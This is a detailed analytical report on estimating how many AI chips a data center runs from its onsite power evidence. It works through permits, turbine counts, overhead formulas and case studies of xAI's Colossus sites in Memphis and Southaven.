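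Global Energy Monitor records the status of individual generating units. Its total includes units still in pre-construction, such as the 41 turbines at Abilene, so it covers more than plants under construction.

Cleanview may be counting data center load while BloombergNEF counts generator capacity, which could explain part of the gap between their totals of 73 GW and 126 GW. Cleanview's earlier total was data center capacity. If the 73 GW is too, those sites would need about 86 to 133 GW of generators at the ratios in the worked example, a range that includes BloombergNEF's total.

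Holbrook and colleagues find 75 GW of onsite power on order for AI data centers, counting only binding equipment orders. About 20 GW of that was ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about 3 GW of IT capacity to be running on onsite power by the end of the year.

The 3 GW must be converted to generating capacity before it can be compared with the other totals. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, it represents 3.6 to 4.2 GW of facility load. If that load is 65 to 80 percent of generating capacity, the plants total roughly 4.5 to 6.5 GW, which is between 2 and 9 percent of what the trackers count as planned.

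The rest isn't all speculative. Many of the plants are scheduled to open in 2027 or later, and Holbrook and colleagues expect operating capacity to more than double each year for several years. But an estimate of how many AI chips are running today would be far too high if it were based on any of the planned totals.

### Telling real projects from speculative ones

An air permit is weak evidence that a developer will build. Holbrook and colleagues found that Texas issued a permit for a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, for a $900 fee. The developer didn't need a tenant, financing, equipment or a gas supply to get it. Texas also approved 93 turbines with more than 5 GW of capacity for the developer Fermi America, according to E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play*. That approval covers about as much capacity as all the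 onsite plants likely to be running nationally at the end of 2026.

Developers can also abandon their plans after applying for a permit. Project Jupiter's developer applied in November 2025 for two power plants, one with 54 turbines and about 1,677 MW. It withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. Anyone adding up applications without checking their status would count both the abandoned turbines and the fuel cells that replaced them.

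Equipment orders are stronger evidence because manufacturers require deposits. Cleanview found specific deals for about two-thirds of its first 46 projects. But some buyers reserve turbines without a data center site, hoping to use or resell them later. An order is strongest as evidence when it names the site, or when the turbine model and quantity match the site's permit.

Turbine foundations are even better evidence, since they show where the money is being spent. Satellite images of Abilene showed workers clearing land for the turbines in December 2024, and the 360 MW plant was complete 13 months later. An analyst who sees turbine foundations can therefore expect power within about a year if the turbines arrive on time. The date is much less certain if images show only cleared land for the data center and no work on the power plant.

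A late gas connection can delay a site even when everything else is ready. A nearby pipeline is weak evidence that a site will have gas, because other customers may already have reserved its capacity. A firm contract to deliver a set amount of gas each day, or an application to build a connecting pipeline, is better evidence. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due in August 2026, but its builder has moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028.

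Gas contracts can also limit a project's size. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generation. Its gas contract is for 150 million cubic feet a day, which Holbrook and colleagues calculate is enough to run about 750 MW of the engines it has ordered. The developer may sign more contracts, but the current one can't continuously support more than that. This limit doesn't need to be reduced for spare engines, because idle engines burn no gas.

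## Converting facility load into a number of chips

Going from facility load to chips takes two divisions. Epoch AI uses these formulas:

IT power = facility load ÷ peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is a server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. It accounts for ordinary processors, memory and the connections between chips. The IT overhead is the power of all the IT equipment divided by the power of the servers, and it accounts for network switches and management computers. Epoch AI puts these factors at 1.53 and 1.14 for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation. Multiplied together, they give 1.74.

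At a peak PUE of 1.4, the power that a data center needs for each GB200 chip breaks down like this:

| Use | Power per chip (W) |
|---|---|
| The chip itself | 1,200 |
| The rest of the server | 633 |
| Network switches and other IT equipment | 257 |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 836 |
| **Total** | **2,926** |

Forty-one percent of the facility load reaches the chips. Dividing the facility load by the power rating on a chip's data sheet would therefore overestimate the number of chips by a factor of about 2.4.

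### Choosing the overheads

Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. The 1.4 falls between the Uptime Institute's average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW and SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for a typical rented data center. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09, but an annual average is too low for this purpose because cooling takes more power on hot days, and the site's power supply has to cover those days.

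A GB200 chip with its share of the servers and network needs about 2.09 kW. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives 1.2 MW for eight racks, or 2.08 kW per chip. This match is weak evidence for the 2.09 kW figure, which uses an IT overhead that Epoch AI took from the same design.

Stargate Abilene is a better test. Crusoe planned a facility load of 1.2 GW for the eight buildings and, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, or 400,000 in total. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the formulas give about 410,000 chips for 1.2 GW, less than 3 percent above the disclosed total.

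The combined overhead of 1.74 is less accurate for other chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,275 W of server power for each H100, a 700 W chip, which makes the combined overhead 2.08. Using 1.74 would overcount H100s by 19 percent. For the GB300, a later Blackwell version with a 1,400 W chip, the combined overhead is 1.58, so using 1.74 would undercount by 9 percent. When the maker publishes the server power per chip, starting from that figure is safer.

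Sources still differ on the power per chip. Epoch AI's figures give 2.22 kW of IT power per GB300 chip, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW, including a share of the cooling.

### An example with 200 generators

Suppose a permit lists 200 backup generators of 2.5 MW each, and other evidence suggests that they can power the whole site. The analyst doesn't know who will operate the site but expects GB200 chips, which need 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.088 kW each.

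| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator capacity | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Facility load, at 50% or 80% of capacity | 250 MW | 400 MW |
| IT power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 | 179 MW | 333 MW |
| Number of chips, at 2.088 kW each | 86,000 | 160,000 |

The low estimate combines the smallest load with the largest overhead, and the high estimate does the reverse. Knowing the operator narrows the range. The site would hold 100,000 to 160,000 chips if the operator is a large cloud company, and 86,000 to 137,000 if it is not.

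This calculation has to use the maximum load. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who starts from a year's electricity use without correcting for this will count 20 to 40 percent too few chips.

The calculation also assumes that all the servers are for AI. A cloud company may put ordinary servers and storage in the same building, powered by the same generators, and every megawatt they use reduces the number of GB200s the site can power by about 480.

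### Restating the result in H100-equivalents

A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1.979 quadrillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the comparison on 8-bit arithmetic because the major AI labs now use it widely to train and run models. A GB200 chip performs 5 quadrillion of these operations per second, so it counts as 2.53 H100s. The example site would have about 216,000 to 403,000 H100-equivalents.

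Misreading a data sheet can throw this conversion off by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists 720 quadrillion operations per second for a GB200 rack, or 10 quadrillion per chip, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Programmers have mostly ignored this feature, so Epoch AI halves the figure. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 17.5 quadrillion without counting on skipped zeros, so that figure needs no halving and a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100s.

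Product names cause similar confusion. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two AI chips, but Epoch AI finds that people who report "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 chips. The Rubin rack was first called the NVL144 because its maker counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). It has since been renamed the NVL72 but still has 72 chips.

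H100-equivalents compare chips' specifications, but real performance depends on the work. For most chips, the choice of 8-bit arithmetic hardly affects the comparison, because peak speed roughly halves in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin is an exception, since it performs 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, only about four times as many as an H100. Its memory is also only 2.4 times as fast as a GB300's, while its 8-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast. Memory speed tends to limit text generation, so the figure of 8.8 H100-equivalents probably overstates Rubin's advantage there.

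### If the chip generation is wrong

An air permit doesn't list the chips, so the table shows how many of each type the example site could hold with the same 179 to 333 MW of IT power. The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's rating of 227 kW per rack at the highest power setting, multiplied by Epoch AI's IT overhead factor of 1.14.

| Chip | IT power per chip (kW) | H100-equivalents per chip | Number of chips | Total H100-equivalents |
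|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 205,000–383,000 | 135,000–251,000 |
| H100 | 1.45 | 1 | 123,000–229,000 | 123,000–229,000 |
| GB200 | 2.09 | 2.53 | 86,000–160,000 | 216,000–403,000 |
| GB300 | 2.22 | 2.53 | 81,000–150,000 | 204,000–380,000 |
| Rubin | 3.59 | 8.84 | 50,000–93,000 | 439,000–820,000 |

Newer chips use more power each but deliver more computing performance per watt, so assuming the wrong chip skews the estimates of chip count and total performance in opposite directions. Someone who assumed GB200s at a site full of Rubins would overestimate the number of chips by 72 percent and report only half the site's true computing performance. If the site had H100s, the same assumption would underestimate the number of chips by 30 percent and overestimate performance by 76 percent.

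Epoch AI infers which chip a data center uses from the owner's purchases and the date the site opens, allowing three months between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Blackwell B200s. The permit date is a poor substitute for the opening date because a permit issued in 2026 may be for a building that opens in 2027 and uses Rubin chips, which are already in full production. Large sites can also mix chip generations, as Colossus 1 does.

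Power per chip is uncertain even when the chip generation is known, because operators can limit it in software. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin has two default settings, 1,800 W and 2,300 W, and that several AI labs and cloud companies have run earlier chips below their maximum to save power.

Published designs for Rubin fit very different numbers of chips into the same amount of power. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 chips in a 100 MW data center, while Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 into 5 MW. A 300 MW site would hold 120,000 chips under the first plan and 69,000 under the second. Supermicro sizes the cooling for racks running at their full 227 kW. NVIDIA's plan relies on a PUE of 1.1, warm-water cooling and software that moves unused power between racks. NVIDIA cautions that training leaves less power to share than serving users does, so a training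 site would probably hold fewer chips.

Older racks can use the same software. In tests with GB200s serving a model, NVIDIA cut the power reserved for each rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without losing output, so the same total power could support 39 percent more racks. If the example site did this for every rack, its high estimate would rise from 160,000 chips to about 220,000.

### Which step adds the most uncertainty

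For each step, the next table shows the highest estimate the step allows divided by the lowest. The range for IT overhead is the 90 percent interval in Epoch AI's model of AI companies' computing.

| Step | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Facility load as a share of generator capacity | 50–80% | 1.60 |
| Peak PUE | 1.2–1.4 | 1.17 |
| IT overhead | 1.00–1.35 | 1.35 |
| Power reserved per GB200 rack | 90–125 kW | 1.39 |
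| GB200 or Rubin, effect on the number of chips | | 1.72 |
| GB200 or Rubin, effect on H100-equivalents | | 2.03 |

If the analyst knows the chip is a GB200, the conversion from generators to load is the largest source of uncertainty. Multiplying the factors in the first four rows gives 3.5, but the total error would be that large only if every error were in the same direction. If the errors are independent and the ranges are equally reliable, adding the squares of their logarithms gives a combined factor of about 2. The conversion from generators to load accounts for half of the combined variance.

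Chip generation matters more when the goal is H100-equivalents. Adding the choice between GB200 and Rubin widens the combined factor to about 2.6.

Better evidence about the load helps more than refining the overheads. An analyst who finds the IT power in a developer's announcement can skip the first two rows and reduce the factor for a known chip to about 1.6. Using the announced figure also avoids errors from partial backup like Port Washington's, which none of these ranges cover.

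### What a power figure can't show

A data center may have power for chips that nobody has installed yet. NVIDIA advises operators to build the power, cooling and network for the largest number of racks the site could hold, then leave some positions empty if the first users need more power per rack. The generators in the permit may match the full design from the first day.

Chips also take time to start running after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that about 69 percent of Google's AI chips and about 74 percent of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. It assumes a delay of six weeks to six months between sale and use, so a fast-growing company has many chips that aren't yet running.

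You can't tell from power who is using rented chips either, and the user can change while the equipment stays the same. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, which had belonged to its competitor xAI before SpaceX acquired xAI. That agreement would not change the air permit for the site's turbines.

A large AI data center also doesn't necessarily serve a leading AI developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for less visible work. Meta, for example, probably used about half of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, though Epoch AI considers anything from a fifth to two-thirds plausible.

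When the user is known to be an AI developer, the chips could be training a model, running experiments or answering customers' requests. A power figure doesn't show how a site divides its time among these uses. OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, and research computing is itself spread over many projects. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024 and ended that year with roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, so using its total to estimate the size of the training run would overstate it by a factor of 30 to 50.

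## Worked case: counting the turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis

Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, ran mainly on electricity from gas turbines for most of a year, and no air permit listed any of them until July 2025. Outsiders had to count the turbines from the edge of the property, from satellite images and from an airplane. Elon Musk has disclosed how many chips the site held, so an analyst can check how accurate a size estimate each count would have produced.

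### Eighteen turbines in the summer of 2024

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business group, announced the project on June 5, 2024, and xAI began installing turbines at the site, a former Electrolux factory, soon afterward. Neighbors noticed them first, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center, a nonprofit law group that later challenged xAI, asked the Shelby County Health Department for its records on the site. The department, which issues air permits in Memphis, replied on August 1 that it had no construction or operating permit applications for the address.

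The turbines stood outdoors, however, and the make and model of the largest were visible from the property line. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted the rest in satellite images from Planet. Its letter to the department, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), lists at least 18 turbines: four SMT-130s, portable 16 MW machines made by Solar Turbines, and 14 smaller units. Three more were on site but apparently not running yet.

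The lawyers couldn't identify the small units, so they used a press report's figure of 2.5 MW each, which they traced to an X user's reading of satellite images, for a total of about 100 MW. In the notice of intent to sue that it sent xAI in June 2025, the center put these units at 5.2 MW each, which would raise the 2024 total to 137 MW. The original estimate had the right number of machines but was more than a quarter too low because the rating used for 14 of them was wrong.

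An analyst in the same position can measure the trailers and exhaust stacks in the images and compare them with the manufacturers' drawings. The lawyers made a rough comparison of this kind, arguing that the small units looked too big next to the SMT-130s to be much less powerful than 2.5 MW. That gave them a minimum rating, which was enough for their legal argument but not for an estimate of the site's power.

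### Fifteen on paper, 35 from the air

In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that the company described these turbines as permanent. The application didn't cover the temporary turbines that were powering the site, so a count based on it alone would have missed most of the turbines.

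In March, the law center obtained aerial photographs from a flight by SouthWings, a nonprofit that arranges flights for conservation groups. They showed 35 turbines. Data Center Dynamics reports a combined capacity of 422 MW, about the same as the nearby Brownsville gas plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power supplier. Another published total is 421 MW. Either figure gives an average of 12 MW per turbine, so the fleet must have included both smaller and larger machines. Low-altitude photographs help tell them apart because they show the sides of the machines as well as the tops.

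xAI had only applied for permission to operate 15 turbines, but Data Center Dynamics also described the 35 turbines as more than double the number xAI had permission to operate. A pending application is easy to mistake for a permit because the number of machines often stays the same when the agency issues the permit.

xAI's representatives and supporters accepted the count of 35. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a blog, xAI's consultant argued that the 35 turbines on site needed no permits because temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days. Memphis Mayor Paul Young, who supported the project, also told the television station WREG that the company had had 35.

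Days after the law center published the photographs, Young disputed its count, saying that only 15 turbines were running. Bobby White, the chamber's head of government affairs, later repeated this figure to Inside Climate News for *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*. The figure may have come from the permit application, which gives the same number.

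### How a thermal camera shows a running turbine

Gillies describes in *Inside the reporting* how the law center responded by sending up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera. The center dates the images to April 24. DeSmog reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

Every object emits infrared radiation, and the total rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A thermal camera focuses this radiation onto a grid of tiny sensors. In most handheld models, the radiation warms each sensor slightly, which changes its electrical resistance. The camera converts this change into a temperature, which it displays as a color or shade.

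Exhaust leaves a gas turbine at around 500°C. A thermal camera mostly picks up the metal heated by the exhaust, because the gas itself is largely transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use. If the visible part of a running turbine's stack is at 300°C and a stopped turbine's is at 20°C, the hot stack emits about 15 times as much infrared. That difference is hard to miss, even though the temperature reading can be quite inaccurate for shiny metal, which emits less infrared than painted metal at the same temperature.

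The camera also has to be close enough to separate neighboring machines. From a kilometer away, a camera with 640 sensors across a 24-degree field of view can distinguish points about 65 centimeters apart. An exhaust stack two meters wide would span about three sensors, which is enough to count stacks. The thermal sensors on Landsat, a US government satellite program, have pixels about 100 meters wide, so their images can show that a site is hot but not how many turbines it has. According to Inside Climate News, the law center also found heat from the xAI turbines in satellite images from June 2024, which helps date the first turbine startups.

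### What the 33 hot turbines prove

A hot stack is strong evidence that the turbine was burning fuel during the flight or shortly before, since metal takes time to cool. For the mayor to have been right when the airplane flew over, xAI would have had to stop 18 of the 33 turbines shortly beforehand, at a site with little other power.

The images don't show how much electricity the turbines were producing. Many low-NOx turbines adjust their airflow at partial load to keep the flame at a steady temperature, so the exhaust can be nearly as hot at half output as at full output. A turbine spinning without supplying electricity also has hot exhaust. xAI also had a good reason to run its turbines below their maximum. If one fails at a site without a strong grid connection, the others have to make up the loss within seconds, which requires spare capacity. The nameplate capacity of the 33 turbines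 is therefore the most they could have been supplying.

The flight also doesn't show how long the turbines ran or how many ran on other days. It took place a week before xAI connected a large new substation, when the site relied on its turbines more than it would that summer. An analyst who assumed that 33 turbines ran all year would overestimate the site's fuel use and pollution. Repeated flights would give a better picture of how turbine use varied, and fuel records would be better still.

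In June 2025, the environmental group Oilfield Witness released video of emissions from the site. Its director, Sharon Wilson, specializes in optical gas imaging, which makes plumes visible using an infrared camera filtered to the wavelengths that certain gases absorb. The video is evidence that turbines were still running after the grid connection, but it doesn't show their output either.

Interpreting thermal images can take specialist knowledge. When Floodlight filmed xAI's turbines in Southaven with a thermal drone in 2026, its reporter showed the images to a former head of air enforcement at the EPA and two other experts before publishing a count.

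### Half the turbines, according to the chamber

On May 1, 2025, xAI began receiving 150 MW of grid power through the new substation, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). It had also installed 150 MW of batteries for outages and periods of high grid demand. The turbines that had powered the first phase of chips would be removed over the next two months. About half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase until another substation opened in the fall.

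This announcement is hard to reconcile with the claim that only 15 turbines had been running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 278 MW from February 2025, so the whole facility would need about 334 to 389 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Half of 15 average-sized turbines would produce about 90 MW, bringing the total with the grid supply to 240 MW, which is too little even for the servers and network. Half of all 35 would produce about 210 MW, bringing the total to 360 MW, which is within the range the site needed.

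The calculation isn't conclusive, because the 15 turbines could have been the largest ones and some of the chips may have been idle. But it uses only the chamber's description, the capacity from the photographs and the chip count, so it supports the thermal images without relying on them.

### The permit and the removal of the other turbines

On June 17, the law center sent xAI its notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP. By then xAI had removed some of the smaller turbines and installed three larger ones, according to the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), which cites new satellite images. xAI responded that its temporary units complied "with all applicable laws" (Fortune, 2025).

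Young told WREG that the number of turbines had fallen to 21 and that xAI would keep 15 for backup. But *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that images showed 24 on site on July 1, the day before the county issued the permit. The three new turbines could explain the difference if Young's figure was from before they arrived.

The permit covers 15 SMT-130s with a combined capacity of up to 247 MW and expires on January 2, 2027. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* reports that, according to the law center, xAI was already running eight turbines of this model. If those were the only SMT-130s there, then when the county issued the permit, 16 of the 24 turbines on site were not on it, and seven of the 15 on it had yet to arrive.

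It does offer another test of the method that recovered Southaven's capacity from its NOx limits. The Memphis permit allows 87 tons of NOx over any 12 months, or an average of 19.9 pounds an hour. The turbines must meet a limit of 2 parts per million, which corresponds to 0.00737 pounds per million Btu of fuel:

19.9 ÷ 0.00737 = about 2,700 million Btu an hour

At 10,000 to 11,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, that fuel would support 245 to 270 MW. The permitted capacity is 247 MW, so an analyst with only the NOx figures would have overestimated it by at most 9 percent. The close match suggests that the 87 tons came from assuming all 15 turbines run all year, not from a permit threshold.

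In August 2024, the county health department confirmed that the turbines then on site had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. In its 2025 response to public comments, the department classed the unpermitted turbines as "nonroad engines," an exemption that the NAACP (2025) disputed in an appeal. The department said the 15 turbines met all federal, state and local requirements, including those for air quality modeling, the Tri-State Defender reports. The Greater Memphis Chamber praised the permit as "evidence-based decision-making" and described the 15 turbines as a secondary backup behind the batteries.

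xAI then removed the remaining unpermitted turbines. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* links the removal to the notice of intent to sue, and the law center's timeline does the same. The notice may have hastened it, but the chamber had announced the first removals six weeks earlier.

### What each count implies about the chips

The chips at Colossus 1 in the spring of 2025 were H100s and H200s, which have the same power rating. Each accounts for about 1.75 to 2.0 kW of facility load, so the 247 MW in the permit would support roughly 120,000 to 140,000 chips, and the 421 MW in the photographs would support roughly 210,000 to 240,000.

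The estimate also has to include grid supply. Data Center Dynamics reports that the site started with an 8 MW connection, which rose to 150 MW in November 2024. The larger supply was probably approved in November, not delivered then. Mathews (2025) reports in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty* that the local utility was still working on xAI's first power requests when the company announced its expansion in December, and the chamber dates the new connection to May 1. The table therefore uses 8 MW until May, although the supply may have grown in stages before then.

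| Date | Basis for the estimate | Turbines (MW) | Grid (MW) | Chips supported | Chips reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Law center's letter, small units at 2.5 MW | 99 | 8 | 54,000–61,000 | 25,000, then 100,000 on September 2 |
| August 2024 | The same 18 turbines, small units at 5.2 MW | 137 | 8 | 73,000–83,000 | 25,000, then 100,000 on September 2 |
| January 2025 | Application for 15 turbines | 247 | 8 | 128,000–146,000 | 200,000 by February 17 |
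| March 2025 | Photographs of 35 turbines | 421 | 8 | 215,000–245,000 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | Mayor's statement that 15 were running | 180 | 8 | 94,000–107,000 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | Thermal images of 33 hot turbines | 397 | 8 | 203,000–231,000 | 200,000 |
| May 2025 | Chamber's statement that half would stay | 210 | 150 | 180,000–206,000 | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | Permit for 15 turbines | 247 | 150 | 199,000–227,000 | 200,000 |

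The reported chip counts come from Epoch AI's timeline. The rows for the mayor, the thermal images and the chamber assume turbines of average size because none of these sources identifies the individual machines.

Before the grid connection, the thermal images gave the closest estimate, 1 to 16 percent above the reported number. That estimate also used the photographs, which supplied the turbines' ratings. The estimate from the photographs alone was 7 to 23 percent too high. The estimate from the application was 27 to 36 percent too low, and one based on the mayor's statement would have missed about half of the chips.

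The chamber's announcement gives a range that includes the true figure only when combined with the capacity from the photographs. The July permit alone would account for about 60 to 70 percent of the chips, but adding the grid supply gives a good estimate. The same 15 turbines gave a much worse estimate in January because temporary machines missing from the application were still supplying power that later came from the grid.

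In August 2024, xAI was adding chips so quickly that the date of an estimate matters more than the method. Epoch AI lists 25,000 chips on August 11 and 100,000 three weeks later, and the law center wrote its letter between those dates. Running 100,000 chips would take 175 to 200 MW, more than the letter's 18 turbines could have supplied even with the corrected ratings. But the three turbines waiting to start could have closed the gap. If they were also 16 MW machines, the total with the grid would have been 193 MW, enough for 96,000 to 110,000 chips. An analyst predicting the number of chips a few weeks ahead should therefore count idle turbines too.

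### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the reported chip counts. Epoch AI's sources include the July permit, but the breakdown into 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s comes from a post by Musk, so it doesn't depend on a turbine count. Musk had an interest in making the site sound large. Around the same date, the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which may mean that not all 200,000 were in use.

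Anthropic gave a similar total in May 2026, when it agreed to take all of the site's capacity. It announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI's count was 230,000 by then, because xAI had added 30,000 Blackwell chips in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* gives a figure of over 222,000.

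Colossus 1 also had unusually little spare capacity for a site with so little grid power. At full load, 200,000 chips would have needed 350 to 400 MW, or 81 to 93 percent of the turbines' capacity after subtracting the 8 MW from the grid. Applying the 55 to 85 percent range for sites that run entirely on their own turbines, then adding the grid supply, gives an estimate of 120,000 to 209,000 chips. The reported 200,000 is near the top of that range. Mild spring weather helped, because the turbines lost less output than they would in July. xAI may also have accepted a higher risk of interruptions while it waited for more grid power.

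Counting turbines couldn't reveal every change at Colossus 1. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, apparently because xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and couldn't cool all the chips. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November.

### Are the 15 turbines only for backup?

The second new substation was due to bring another 150 MW in the fall of 2025, and by February 2026 Epoch AI could see cables connecting it to the building. That would bring the grid supply to about 300 MW. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW, which means a facility load of 408 to 476 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. At full load, the site would need 108 to 176 MW more than the grid supplies, which the 15 permitted turbines could easily provide.

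The turbines may not have to run often. If the site draws 60 to 80 percent of its capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimates for AI data centers, its typical load would be about 245 to 380 MW, and the grid alone would cover the lower part of that range. The utility could also have increased its supply since then.

Anthropic's "more than 300 megawatts" is more likely to be IT power than power for the whole site. Dividing 300 MW by 220,000 chips gives 1.36 kW each, slightly less than an H100 needs for its server and network alone. Epoch AI also assumes the figure is IT power. If it instead covered the whole site, the grid could carry nearly all of it.

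The chip estimate depends heavily on whether the turbines are counted only as backup or as part of the main supply. Grid power alone is 300 MW, enough for 150,000 to 171,000 H100-class chips. Including the turbines raises the total to 547 MW, enough for 273,000 to 313,000. Anthropic's figure of over 220,000 lies between these two ranges.

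## Worked case: the Southaven turbines that power Colossus 2

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, runs on gas turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The site had three turbines in August 2025 and 69 by July 2026, with a total nameplate capacity of about 1.8 GW. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the 1.5 GW the site had reached by May to the largest nuclear generating unit in the country.

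None of the 69 turbines had an air permit. Analysts could still follow the fleet's growth through emails to the state regulator, aerial and satellite images, and, from July 2026, a state order that lists every machine.

### Mississippi's two-paragraph letter

xAI's affiliate MZX Tech bought the Southaven property in July 2025. On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to generate power there. The department replied four days later with a two-paragraph letter, which the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes. It exempted the turbines from permitting because each would stay attached to a flatbed trailer, making it "mobile," and would be on site for less than 12 months, making it "temporary."

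The exemption depends on Mississippi's state implementation plan, its rules for meeting national air quality standards. Because the EPA has approved the plan, federal courts can enforce it. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the plan requires a permit to build a stationary source of air pollution, with 15 listed exclusions. One exclusion covers mobile sources, but none covers temporary use. The legal question is therefore whether a turbine that generates power in one place counts as mobile because it sits on a trailer.

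Shelby County, Tennessee, had taken a similar view at Colossus 1, where it classed the unpermitted turbines as "nonroad engines." Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the NAACP, accepts that the Clean Air Act has exceptions for mobile turbines. But he told reporters that these exceptions generally cover much smaller machines, such as a backup diesel engine towed behind a car, according to DeSoto County News.

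With the exemption, xAI didn't have to submit an application or wait for public comments. The fleet was also missing from other official documents an analyst might check. Qiang and colleagues found that a November 2025 draft ozone plan for the county omits the fleet, although the plan projects emissions through 2036. When commenters raised the temporary turbines during the review of the permanent plant, the state excluded the turbines because they didn't need a construction permit.

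### The EPA's turbine rule

On January 15, 2026, the EPA issued new emission standards for stationary combustion turbines and reiterated that portable turbines like xAI's need permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* quotes the agency's reasoning that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all." An earlier federal standard defined a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle for portability.

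The new rule has a separate category for temporary turbines, which can stay at one location for up to 24 months. Eligible new gas turbines in this category may emit NOx at up to 25 parts per million, compared with a limit of 2 for the permanent Southaven plant. The EPA set the looser limit partly because commenters argued that SCR was too complex for equipment that companies need quickly. Time used by a replacement turbine that does the same job counts toward the same 24 months, which makes it harder to extend a temporary stay by swapping turbines.

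Turbines in this category have a looser emission limit but still count as stationary sources, so the category doesn't support Mississippi's argument that trailer-mounted turbines are mobile and need no permit. Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that the EPA rule left permitting decisions to the states and didn't change the regulator's determination under state regulations. The EPA declined to answer questions about xAI's turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities on permits.

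### Counting from emails and photographs

xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, kept the state informed by email as the turbines arrived. The NAACP attached the emails to its complaint. They show three Solar SMT-130s on site by August 18, 2025, and a plan for 16 turbines in total. By September 10 the plan had grown to 18, with a combined output of 400.5 MW. On December 11 the consultant reported that nine more would arrive within a week, bringing the total to 27.

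The NAACP lists those 27 turbines by model and gives them a combined capacity of at least 495 MW:

| Model | Number | Rating in the complaint, each (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT-130 | 14 | 13 | 182 |
| TM2500, Gen 6 | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| TM2500, Gen 7 and Gen 8 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| M35 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| **All turbines** | **27** | | **495** |

These ratings probably reflect the turbines' expected output in Southaven, not their nameplate capacity. The permit for Colossus 1 allows 247 MW for 15 SMT-130s, or about 16.5 MW each. The consultant's 400.5 MW for the first 18 turbines also looks like a nameplate figure, because it is the exact total with the SMT-130s at 16.5 MW each, the TM2500s at 25 MW each and the M35 at 35 MW. An analyst comparing the two totals would therefore underestimate how much capacity xAI added in December.

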